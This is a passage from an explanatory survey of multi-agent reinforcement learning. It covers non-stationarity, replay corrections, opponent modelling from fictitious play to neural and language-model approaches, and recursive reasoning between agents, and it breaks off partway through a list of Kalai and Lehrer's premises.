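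A partner that is still learning doesn't stay at 90%, either. If its probability of playing A rises by 0.01 between updates, the value of A rises by 0.1, and an estimate with a learning rate of 0.1 ends up trailing it by about 1. Each agent's adjustments can also prompt further adjustments by the other. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one agent leans towards paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then responds to that, and the cycle may never end.

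Agents can keep their environment stationary while they learn by not acting on what they learn until they have finished. *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) analyses independent Q-learners that collect all their data with fixed policies. Part of their error then shrinks as fast as it would for a single agent. The rest disappears only if the problem is separable, meaning that the agents do not really affect each other. The matching game shows why this error remains. If both agents gather data by choosing at random, each faces a stationary problem and correctly learns that A and B are both worth 5. Because the two values are equal, they do not help the agents match.

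### Why replaying old experience makes it worse

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. It usually stores past steps in a replay memory and trains the network on random samples from it. Replay reuses each experience many times and keeps the network from fitting only the latest ones. When other agents are also learning, however, the memory holds rewards that the agent earned while the others followed policies they have since changed.

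Suppose the memory contains 1,000 plays of A from when the partner was at 50%, and 100 from after it moved to 90%. Their average reward is 5.4. Even if the memory keeps only the latest 1,000 plays, 875 of them must come from after the move before the average is within 0.5 of 9. Without replay, the same change took twenty updates.

Early deep multi-agent systems therefore used short memories or none, which wasted data. Foerster and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The first, importance sampling, stores the probability of the other agents' actions with each experience. During training, the agent weights that experience by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. In the example, an old round in which the partner played A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one in which it played B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The old data then average ½ × 1.8 × 10 + ½ × 0.2 × 0 = 9, the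 correct new value. This method requires access to the other agents' policies, which an agent on its own lacks, so it suits a designer who trains the whole team. The correction is also inexact when the agents see only part of the state.

The second alternative, a "fingerprint", adds the training iteration number and the other agents' current rate of random exploration to the network's inputs. The network can then learn that the same action was worth little early in training and a lot later on. This works because the memory contains only the policies that the other agents went through, in order, so their position in that sequence is enough to tell them apart.

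Foerster and colleagues tested fingerprints and importance sampling on battles in the video game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers on each side. Each soldier on the learning team was a separate agent that saw only its surroundings. Ordinary replay still did better than no replay in every setting, even though it included stale data. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved greatly on ordinary replay, while importance sampling helped only slightly because its weights became erratic once the agents explored less. Combining the two didn't help further. The gains were smaller for networks with memory, and neither method helped them in the three-soldier battles. These networks could already estimate roughly how old an experience was, since agents that move at random are probably early in training.

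*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another fix, in which the agents store their experiences together and later replay the same moments at the same time. Each agent then at least learns from the same rounds as its partners.

### Randomness, hidden states and a changing world

Randomness can look like non-stationarity in an agent's record of rewards. A slot machine that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is unpredictable, but it is stationary because its average stays at 5, and more data brings the agent's estimate closer to that average. A partner that always plays A with probability one half is also stationary, and it produces the same pattern of rewards if the agent receives 10 when the partner plays A and 0 otherwise. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, lists randomness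 and non-stationarity as separate difficulties for teams of independent learners.

Under partial observability, the rules are fixed but the agent cannot see everything they depend on. If A gave a reward of 10 whenever a hidden light was green, the agent would see long runs of high and low rewards. Showing it the light would permanently solve the problem, but showing an independent learner the full state of the matching game would change nothing, because that game has only one state.

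An environment can also be non-stationary without other learners. The Mars rover's slope might erode and become more dangerous, and the rover can track this change with the same methods it would use for a changing partner. Unlike the slope, though, a partner changes in response to what the agent has learned, so the agent helps cause the changes it has to track.

### Is anything non-stationary if the others count as part of the state?

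Arguably, non-stationarity arises only because the state leaves things out. Suppose the partner is the earlier Q-learner, whose table holds 6 for A and 4 for B. If the agent plays B, there is a 5% chance that the partner also plays B and its entry for B rises. Otherwise, the partner's entry for A falls to 5.4. These probabilities are the same whenever the partner's table holds 6 and 4. If the state includes the table, the agent is again in an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities and rewards that don't change over time.

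This is mathematically correct, and it is more accurate than saying that the environment "changes over time", because the change depends partly on what the agent does. If the agent keeps playing B, four failures with A will bring the partner's entry for A below 4 and the partner will switch, but it won't switch if the agent plays A. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which other learners make the agent's history matter as well as the current state.

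Adding the table to the state does little to help the agent, however, because the agent cannot see the table, so the problem becomes partially observable instead of non-stationary. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) concludes that each agent would, in principle, have to maintain a belief about both the state and the other agents' policies. The enlarged state can also be enormous. If the partner is a neural network, it includes every weight, which Foerster and colleagues considered far too much to feed into a value function. Q-learning's guarantee also requires the agent to visit every state repeatedly, but a learning partner may never return to exactly the same table.

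The objection is most useful when the partner has few possible policies. A hidden-mode Markov decision process, one of the models in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, assumes that the environment switches at random between a small number of modes. Each mode is an ordinary decision process, and the agent infers from its observations which one is active. If the partner adopts a policy that none of the modes represents, any mode the agent infers will be wrong. The fingerprint is an even simpler version of the same idea, which replaces all of the other agents' weights with two numbers.

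### Ignoring change and forgetting the past

In their survey, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how they deal with non-stationarity, from the simplest to the most sophisticated. An algorithm can ignore it, forget old experience, respond to a particular kind of opponent its designer had in mind, learn a model of the opponent, or use "theory of mind" to reason about an opponent that is itself reasoning about the agent. The third kind includes Minimax-Q, which assumes that the opponent always tries to minimise the agent's reward. Papoudakis and colleagues add a remedy from deep learning, which is to use central critics that receive all agents' actions during training.

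Algorithms that **ignore** the problem, such as ordinary Q-learning with a shrinking learning rate, assume a stationary environment. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, does too. Like the joint-action learner, it relies on how often the opponent has taken each action. Suppose a partner in the matching game has played A 90 times and B 10 times, then switches to B for good. Fictitious play keeps choosing A and earns nothing for 80 rounds, until the counts are equal.

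In the survey's example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates at random a quarter of the time. Defecting is the best response, and an agent using fictitious play soon learns it. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, an agent that keeps defecting earns 1 per round when it could earn 3 by cooperating. Ignoring change can still work well if the other agents hardly change, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite several multi-agent problems in which plain Q-learning had some success.

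Algorithms that **forget** give recent experience more weight. A constant learning rate has this effect. At a rate of 0.1, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining influence with every later update. Sliding-window methods use only the latest observations. If fictitious play counted only the last 20 rounds, it would respond to the switch from A to B after about 9 rounds instead of 80. But it would do worse against a partner that always plays A with 55% probability. About a quarter of the time, the last 20 rounds would contain more Bs than As, and the agent would choose the wrong action. With a longer window, the agent would make this mistake less often but adapt to real changes more slowly. The best length depends on how fast the partner changes, which the agent doesn't know.

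Other algorithms vary the speed of learning:

- WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") takes small steps when it is winning and large ones when it is losing. It counts itself as winning if its current policy earns more than the average of its past policies would.
- CoLF ("change or learn fast"), which aims at cooperation, learns slowly while its rewards are changing unexpectedly and quickly once they are steady.
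- Frequency-adjusted Q-learning uses a higher learning rate for actions that the agent rarely takes, since the estimates for those are the most likely to be out of date.

These algorithms have narrow convergence guarantees. A theoretical version of WoLF provably converges when two copies play each other in a game where each has two actions. WoLF-PHC, the practical version, was also designed to play against itself, and according to the survey, its convergence guarantees no longer hold against an opponent that learns differently.

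Forgetting also doesn't help with changes that the agent never observes. Suppose an agent has learned to defect against a partner that always defects, and the partner then switches to tit-for-tat. As long as the agent keeps defecting, so does the partner, and the agent's new data look just like the old. The survey describes R-max#, an algorithm that addresses this by exploring again. If the agent hasn't tried an action in some state for a while, R-max# erases its estimates for that action in that state and assumes the best possible reward, which gives the agent a reason to try it again.

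### Detecting a change from a team's returns

An agent could wait for evidence that something has changed instead of forgetting at a constant rate. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) presents a detector that needs only the team's return from each episode. It averages the last eight returns, measures how sharply that average is moving, and tests statistically whether the latest ten measurements differ from earlier ones.

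In the test task, a speaker agent sees which colour marks the goal and sends a message, and a listener agent sees the landmarks and moves. The agents trained for 40,000 episodes, and halfway through, the experiment changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. It ran each scenario three times and compared the full detector with two simpler versions.

| Detector | Episodes until first alarm (reward rule / colours) | Alarms before the change (reward rule / colours) |
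|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 251 / 262 | 11 / 8 |
| Without the measure of movement | 104 / 52 | 298 / 300 |
| Test on raw returns | 18,424 / 4,178, each in one run of three | 0 / 0.3 |

The second detector raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so its seemingly fast first alarms, 52 or 104 episodes after the change, are about what one would expect from chance. The full detector's false alarms were roughly 2,000 episodes apart, so its delay of about 250 episodes is better evidence that it detected a change. However, its performance depends heavily on its settings. Changing one parameter from ⅔ to ½ raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 44, and setting it to 1 made the detector miss the colour change in all three runs.

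Both changes altered the task, not a teammate's policy. The agents were learning from each other throughout, and the detector had to treat that learning as background. The experiment therefore provides evidence about detecting changes in the task, but it doesn't show whether team returns would reveal that one partner had changed.

### Guarantees against an opponent whose actions are hidden

In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study how well an agent can do when it sees the state and its own reward but never the opponent's actions or policy. Both sides act simultaneously, and the opponent may change its policy in any way between episodes. Earlier work had shown that an agent in this setting cannot always do about as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight unless the number of episodes it plays grows exponentially with episode length.

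Liu and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark: what the agent could have guaranteed itself if, in every state, it had faced the worst of the policies that the opponent actually used there. Against an opponent that never changes, this is the same as the best fixed policy. Over K episodes, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the game, their algorithm falls short of the benchmark by at most about

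the smaller of √K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK)

Here L is one plus the number of times the opponent switched policies. C is the total amount by which the opponent's policies differed from a single reference policy, so it is 0 if the opponent never changes and grows at most in proportion to K. For a million episodes, the formula gives 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 2,000 for one that switches three times, and about 11,000 if C is as large as K and the opponent switches constantly. The best earlier bound, K^(2/3), was 10,000 even for a fixed opponent.

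The algorithm doesn't need C or L as inputs. It compares an optimistic estimate of its reward with the reward it actually receives. When the gap is larger than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, the algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again. It is not known whether any algorithm can beat K^(2/3) in the worst case, as the best known lower bound is √K.

The benchmark is easy to meet in cooperative settings. Suppose a partner in the matching game plays only A in half of the episodes and only B in the rest. No single policy guarantees more than 5 against both, so an agent that averages 5 meets the benchmark, even though matching the partner every time would earn 10.

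### Language models that learn from each other's answers

In most of these examples, the other learners are a nuisance, but in *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) use them as the source of the reward. They train two language models at once on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. Each model writes twelve solutions to a problem, and its most common final answer becomes its vote. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the *other* model's vote, and 0 if not. Because the other model's policy determines the reward function, the same answer to the same problem can go from earning 0 to earning 1 as that model learns.

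This is close to a matching game and also has more than one stable outcome. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two models, one problem, and a single wrong answer. Let p_A and p_B be the models' initial probabilities of answering correctly. Both models converge to the right answer if p_A + p_B is greater than 1, and to the wrong one if it is less than 1. If a model is instead rewarded for matching its own vote, it converges to whichever answer it already prefers.

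With starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the stronger model therefore corrects the weaker one, which would have become more and more wrong by itself. At 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 0.9, and the weaker model instead keeps its partner from the right answer it would have reached alone.

In the experiments, the help outweighed the harm. Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models, each with a Qwen model and a Llama model of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and gave one model in each pair reworded versions of the problems. Average scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science rose by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. All four models also scored higher than copies trained with the correct answers. Co-RL trains two models and self-rewarding trains only one, but Co-RL still did better when both methods had the same total budget.

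The gains depended on the models making different mistakes. By the end of training, two models from the same family agreed on 80% of problems on average, and models from different families on 68%. Across twelve runs, the correlation between lower agreement and larger gains over self-rewarding was 0.88. Self-rewarding could also collapse late in training, as wrong votes reinforced themselves. In one comparison where this happened, the models trained with Co-RL finished about 22 points higher on a standard mathematics test.

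In one comparison, a model did slightly better when its partner was also learning, and was therefore a moving target. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average of 55.8% when a 3-billion-parameter model served only as its teacher, and 57.4% when the two trained together, each rewarding the other. With joint training, the smaller model also improved from 42.1% to 47.8%.

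## Modelling another agent from its past actions

An agent can use another agent's past actions to estimate that agent's policy, and then play a best response to the estimate, instead of treating the other agent as part of a changing environment. Researchers call this opponent modelling, even when the two agents are partners.

An agent can model another agent's goals, plans and beliefs as well as how it selects actions, as Albrecht and Stone (2017) note in *Multiagent Learning*, a conference tutorial. Their 2018 survey of the field also covers methods that infer an agent's type, meaning which of several candidate policies it follows. A model of a partner's goal can predict its behaviour in new situations. For example, a foraging agent that knows which item its partner is heading for can predict the partner's moves even from squares where it has never seen the partner.

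### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, George Brown's counting method from the previous section, works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a count for each of its partner's actions. The starting counts need not be whole numbers.
2. It divides each count by the total and treats the results as the partner's policy.
3. It plays a best response to that policy.
4. It adds 1 to the count of the action that the partner took, and returns to step 2.

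Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) point out in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* that the estimates used in fictitious play are those a Bayesian agent would make if it believed its partner drew every action from the same unknown probabilities, whatever has happened so far. When both agents use fictitious play, this belief is false for both, because each changes its actions in response to the other.

Agents using this method stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, provided each would strictly lose by switching alone. If the frequencies of their actions converge, those frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. Leaving aside complications from ties, the frequencies always converge in two-player zero-sum games, in games with two agents and two actions each, and in common-payoff games, which a later section covers.

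But agents can earn nothing even while the frequencies of their actions settle. For example, in the matching game, agent 1 might start with counts of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and agent 2 with counts of 1.5 for A and 1 for B.

| Round | Agent 1's counts (A, B) | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2's counts (A, B) | Agent 2 plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | B | 1.5, 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | A | 1.5, 2 | B | 0 |
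| 3 | 2, 2.5 | B | 2.5, 2 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 2.5 | A | 2.5, 3 | B | 0 |

Every two rounds add 1 to all four counts, so the pattern repeats forever and the agents never match. Their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 5 per round. After 100 rounds, each agent expects to earn 5.02 in the next round, although it has earned nothing so far. Fudenberg and Kreps describe the same failure in a game where the agents prefer different ways of coordinating.

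The estimated frequencies are correct, since each agent plays A half the time. But the agents model each other's frequencies separately, so they miss the correlation between their actions. Independent actions would match in half of the rounds, but these agents only play AB and BA. Their actions are correlated because they respond in opposite ways to their shared history. A third agent betting on whether the first two will match would make the same mistake if it counted their actions separately, but not if it counted their joint actions.

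An agent that recorded which action follows which would notice that its partner always switches, and could use this to match the partner's next action. But the partner is also counting past actions, and after the first match it would repeat its action instead of switching, so the agent's model would be out of date as soon as the agent used it.

The example also depends on both ways of matching being equally good. If matching on B were worth 7, the agents would match on A in round 2 and stay there. If it were worth 9.7, they would not do so until round 32. Fudenberg and Kreps note that in games with two agents and two actions, almost any small change to the payoffs removes this lasting correlation, but they conjecture that it can persist despite such changes in larger games.

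### Shapley's game

In larger games, the frequencies may never settle. Fudenberg and Kreps credit the first nontrivial example to Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1964. In a standard version, each agent has three actions (agent 1's payoff comes first):

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
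| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Agent 1 is rewarded for matching agent 2's action. Agent 2 is rewarded for playing C against A, A against B, and B against C. In the only equilibrium, each agent plays the three actions with equal probability and earns ⅓ on average.

Suppose both agents start with A and empty counts, and change actions only when another action looks strictly better. Agent 2 switches to C as soon as it has seen agent 1 play A. Agent 1 switches to C once it has seen C more often than A, and agent 2 then switches to B. The joint actions AA, AC, CC, CB, BB and BA come in runs of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds, and the cycle starts again with 29 rounds of AA. Each run keeps being longer than the last, by roughly half, because it has to outweigh a longer history.

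As a result, the share of A among agent 2's actions is 66% after 74 rounds, 11% after 427 and 60% after 956, and it never converges. Agent 1's predictions are worst just after its estimate of an action's probability peaks. In round 75, when agent 1 estimates that agent 2 plays A 66% of the time, agent 2 switches to C, and agent 1 earns nothing for 44 rounds.

Even so, the agents do better than in equilibrium. Exactly one of them receives 1 in every round, so the average payoff per agent is ½ instead of ⅓. In the matching game, by contrast, the agents' beliefs converged while they received nothing. So whether beliefs converge is a poor guide to the agents' payoffs.

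### Exploiting an agent through its model

An agent that always responds to its model in the same way lets others influence it by changing what it observes. Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate this with the following game:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays top** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Agent 1 earns more from bottom than from top whatever agent 2 does. If it always plays bottom, agent 2 learns to play left, and agent 1 earns 2 points per round and agent 2 earns 1. But if agent 2 uses fictitious play, agent 1 can play top until agent 2 expects it often enough to switch to right. After 20 rounds of bottom, this takes 11 rounds of top, and in each of them agent 1 earns one point less than it would by playing bottom. From then on both earn more, 3 and 2 points per round.

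However, agent 1 can go further by playing top just over a third of the time and bottom otherwise. Agent 2's counts still favour right, so agent 1 averages about 3.7. Agent 2 averages about 0.7, less than it earned before agent 1 began to steer it. Agent 2 is vulnerable because its model assumes that agent 1 isn't responding to it.

### Inferring a type

Action counts cannot represent a partner that alternates or copies. A more flexible method starts with a list of types and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every action:

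Pr(type | history, action) ∝ Pr(type | history) × π_type(action | history)

The agent multiplies each type's current probability by the probability that that type would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose an agent in the matching game considers three types of partner equally likely. A steady partner plays A, an alternating partner plays the action it didn't play last round, and a copying partner repeats the agent's last action. Each type follows its rule 90% of the time and plays the other action the rest of the time. In the last round, the partner played A and the agent played B.

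The partner now plays B. A steady partner would have done this with probability 0.1, and an alternating or copying partner with probability 0.9. The steady type's probability therefore falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%. The agent also played B in this round, so the next round can separate the other two types. An alternating partner would probably play A, and a copying partner would probably play B. In that round, the partner plays A.

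| Type | At first | After the partner plays B | After it then plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Alternating | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| Copying | 33% | 47% | 9% |

If the agent played A in that last round, it now expects the partner to play B next with a probability of about 0.75. Fictitious play with equal starting counts would predict A, because the partner has played A twice and B once.

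The agent learns this quickly only because its list is short, and the list may not include the partner's real policy. For example, the list might contain one type that plays A 90% of the time and one that plays A 30% of the time, while the partner actually plays A 60% of the time. Each A triples the odds in favour of the 90% type, and each B multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% type by seven. After 50 rounds with 30 As, an agent that began with even odds is 99.7% sure that it faces the 30% type. It therefore plays B and earns 4 per round. If it had simply counted the partner's actions, it would have played A and earned 6.

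More data would make this agent more certain but no more accurate. It could discover the problem by checking how well its best type fits the data. A partner that plays A 30% of the time has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing it 30 or more times in 50 rounds.

As with fictitious play, old evidence makes the agent slow to notice a change. If the partner alternates for 20 rounds and then settles on A, the agent needs about ten more rounds before it considers the steady type as likely as the alternating one.

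### Neural models of other agents

In a complex environment, nobody can write out a useful list of types by hand. A neural opponent model learns to describe other agents from data, usually in three steps:

1. **Encoding.** A neural network reads a record of past interaction and compresses it into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. **Prediction.** During training, a second network uses the embedding to predict something about the other agent, such as its next action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the errors, so the embedding comes to contain whatever helps the prediction.
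3. **Acting.** The agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, along with the current observation.

These systems differ in what they encode, what they predict, and what the agent must be able to observe after training.

An early example was the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON), which He He and Jordan Boyd-Graber published in 2016. It encoded hand-picked statistics about the opponent's past behaviour and combined them with the state in a deep Q-network. It could learn from the agent's rewards alone, or it could also be trained to predict the opponent's behaviour. The agent had to observe the opponent during play to compute the statistics.

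*Machine Theory of Mind*, a 2018 paper by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, describes a network that observes agents in small grid worlds without acting itself. The network requires a record of an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes and in the current one, which it encodes to predict the agent's next action and which object it will go for.

LIAM ("local information agent modelling"), which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht published in 2021, removed the need for access to the other agents' observations and actions at execution. Its encoder computes an embedding from only the agent's own observations and actions. During training, a second network uses this embedding to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions, which the designer can record. The agent doesn't need the second network at execution.

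Later work has changed both the prediction target and the opponents used in training. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that an opponent's actions always reveal its intentions. It trains the embedding to predict the agent's own future rewards, so an opponent's habits matter only if they affect the agent. *SOM* (2026), which applies opponent modelling to agents built on language models, reviews several other approaches, including GSCU and OEOM. GSCU trains a single policy to respond to any opponent embedding. OEOM continually generates new kinds of opponents for training, which should make the agent less likely to meet an unfamiliar kind later.

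### When a neural opponent model helps

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested the conditions under which an opponent model helps. They point out that researchers usually report only whether such a model beats a baseline. In their experiments, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each item is worth 1 to the agent that reaches it first, or ½ to each if they arrive together. Agents cannot see through walls, and they can see only two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog.

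The learning agent is a deep Q-network with a separate opponent model. The model encodes the agent's last 50 observations and the changes between them, because a change can show that the opponent has just moved out of view. It predicts how likely the opponent is to be heading for each square, and the Q-network receives this probability map as an extra input.

To get training targets, Petran and Edelkamp checked after each game which item the opponent had reached, and labelled the steps leading up to it with that item's location. The labelling uses the full state of the game, but at execution the model needs only the agent's own observations. They also had to train the model on recorded games first, because when both networks started from scratch, the early maps were noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered.

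The table below is for a map with seven scattered items, where an even split gives each agent 3.5. It shows how many more items per game the agent collected than the same Q-network without an opponent model. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the predicted map with zeros after training.

| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with the model | Advantage with the map blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
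| Forager used in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Forager used in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Forager new to the agent | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Forager new to the agent | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against foragers, which try to reach food. It made little difference against the tracker, which sees everything and heads for the food nearest the learner. The tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, so predicting it gives the learner little new information. On a second map, with five items close together, the model added at most 0.23 items against the training opponent wherever the baseline trained well. Losing a race to an item matters little there because another is nearby.

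The agent also depended on its model. Against the training opponent, blanking out the map lowered the agent's score by 1.1 items in thick fog and about 0.5 in thin fog. In most of these settings, the agent then did worse than one that had never had a model. Some of this drop may be because the Q-network was never given a blank map in training.

The agents in those results learned from three steps of reward at a time. With one step, as in the Q-learning rule described earlier, the baseline often failed to train properly. On the scattered map in thin fog, all three baseline runs ended at 37–46% of an even split. No run with the opponent model collapsed, and the agent kept 0.84 of its 1.50-item advantage when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map, so here the model helped mainly by making training more stable.

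Simple memory can replace some of the model's benefit. When both agents also had a record of where they last believed the food and the opponent to be, the model's advantage on the scattered map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. The baseline also lacked the 50-observation history, so the experiment cannot fully separate the value of predicting goals from the value of remembering past observations. Each setting had only three training runs, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. All the opponents followed fixed rules, so the study doesn't show how well such a model works against an opponent that is learning.

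### Language models that predict without acting on it

A language model can infer an opponent's behaviour from a written record of the game, without any change to its weights. Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and several others in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which is better. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

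GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that alternated between football and ballet. It chose football every time, so it matched its partner in half of the rounds and averaged 5 points. It would have averaged 8.5 by alternating in step with its partner. An agent that relied on action counts would make the same mistake, because against a partner that chooses football half the time, it would expect 5 points from football and only 3.5 from ballet.

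But GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next choice, it was correct from round 5 onwards. When it predicted the same game as an outside observer, it was correct from round 3. They then had it predict the partner's choice before making its own, and it began to alternate in round 5.

The same change helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played with the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the participants' scores did not differ significantly.

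An accurate model doesn't necessarily make an agent more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance how this partner would behave, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

Some later models coordinated better. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Claude 3.5 almost perfectly.

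Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the gap between prediction and action inside three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They trained linear classifiers to read information about the opponent from each model's internal activations, then compared the results with the model's statements and actions. The internal estimates of the opponent's policy were more accurate than the stated ones. A best response to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play.

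The internal estimates had weaknesses too. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in the odds between two types after each action. Llama's estimates changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later in the game. In all three models, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting level by round 10. Accuracy also dropped when an opponent's type depended on two things at once, such as its play in blue rounds and its play in red rounds.

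Adding the internal estimate to the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs, so the benefit Akata and colleagues found from prediction may not apply to every model and game. The three models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and in these games they had to reply with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined how a language model's written reasoning affects its play in iterated games. As the model reasoned, it became better at identifying an unconditional cooperator, a random player and a grim trigger player, and more likely to choose the best action against each. But it did better against tit-for-tat before reasoning than afterwards.

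### Predicting the next action or the whole policy

In a repeated game, an agent can correctly predict its opponent's next action and still choose badly in response. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. An agent that predicts cooperation gets the most in that round by defecting. But if it knows that its opponent answers a defection with three rounds of defection, it can work out that defecting yields at most 5 over four rounds, compared with 12 for cooperating.

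Kang tested this difference by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five kinds of repeated games, each at least 200 rounds long. With Akata and colleagues' method of predicting first, the copies always ended up playing some equilibrium but never followed the cooperative pattern that Kang had described in the prompt. In a second method, each copy chose a complete strategy from a list to represent its opponent, based on the history so far, and then simulated how its own options would play out against that strategy. The copies then followed the cooperative pattern in 99.5–100% of the late rounds, or 73–79% when they also had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards.

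These scores probably overstate how well the second method would work against an unknown opponent, because the prompt told each copy to expect the cooperative strategy, which was on the list. Kang also proves that agents using this method eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, but the proof requires each agent's list to include the strategy its opponent uses.

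## Agents that model each other at the same time

An agent that models its partner often assumes that the partner isn't modelling it back. If both agents build models, agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do, and so on without end. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the same regress arises if each agent runs the other's program to see what it will choose. Agent 1 simulates agent 2 simulating agent 1, and neither simulation finishes.

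### Stopping at a finite level

Level-k reasoning, which economists use to describe people who think only a few steps ahead, ends the regress at a level-0 agent, which is assumed to follow some simple fixed policy. A level-1 agent plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays a best response to level 1, and so on.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor with two lanes. If they take different lanes, both earn 10, and if they take the same lane, both earn 0. Level-0 robots always take lane A, so a level-1 robot takes B, a level-2 robot takes A, and a level-3 robot takes B. A level-1 robot and a level-2 robot therefore pass each other. Two level-1 robots both take B, because each expects the other to take A. If each then concludes that its partner is at level 1 and moves up to level 2, both take A. If they keep moving up one level at a time together, they will keep choosing the same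 lane and never pass each other.

Reasoning at a higher level can't solve this problem. If agent 1 reasons at level k and agent 2 at level m, agent 1's model is right only if k = m + 1, and agent 2's only if m = k + 1. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one agent is always wrong about the other's level. The mistake is sometimes harmless. In the matching game, for example, if level 0 plays A, agents at every level play A. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) finds the same mistake in many algorithms designed to influence how another agent learns, since each implicitly assumes that the other agent isn't doing the same.

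The interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, applies finite levels of reasoning to sequential problems with hidden states. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of a physical state and a model of its partner. Each model includes the partner's beliefs, including those about the agent. At the bottom level, an agent treats the actions of others as random noise. The agent can be unsure which model fits its partner, but it considers only models in which the partner reasons at a lower level than the agent does. The number of models grows quickly with the number of levels. If each model contains five possible models of the agent below it, four levels lead to 5⁴ = 625 models at the bottom.

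### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A Bayesian agent can do without levels. It starts with a prior over its partner's possible policies, updates it after every action, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents who learn about each other this way come close to a Nash equilibrium, under five premises:

1. The agents play the same game in every round, forever, and discount later rewards.
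2. Each agent knows its own payoff table. It need not know anyone else's.
3. Each agent sees the joint action after every round.
4. Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, assumes that the others choose independently given the history, and maximises its expected return under those beliefs.
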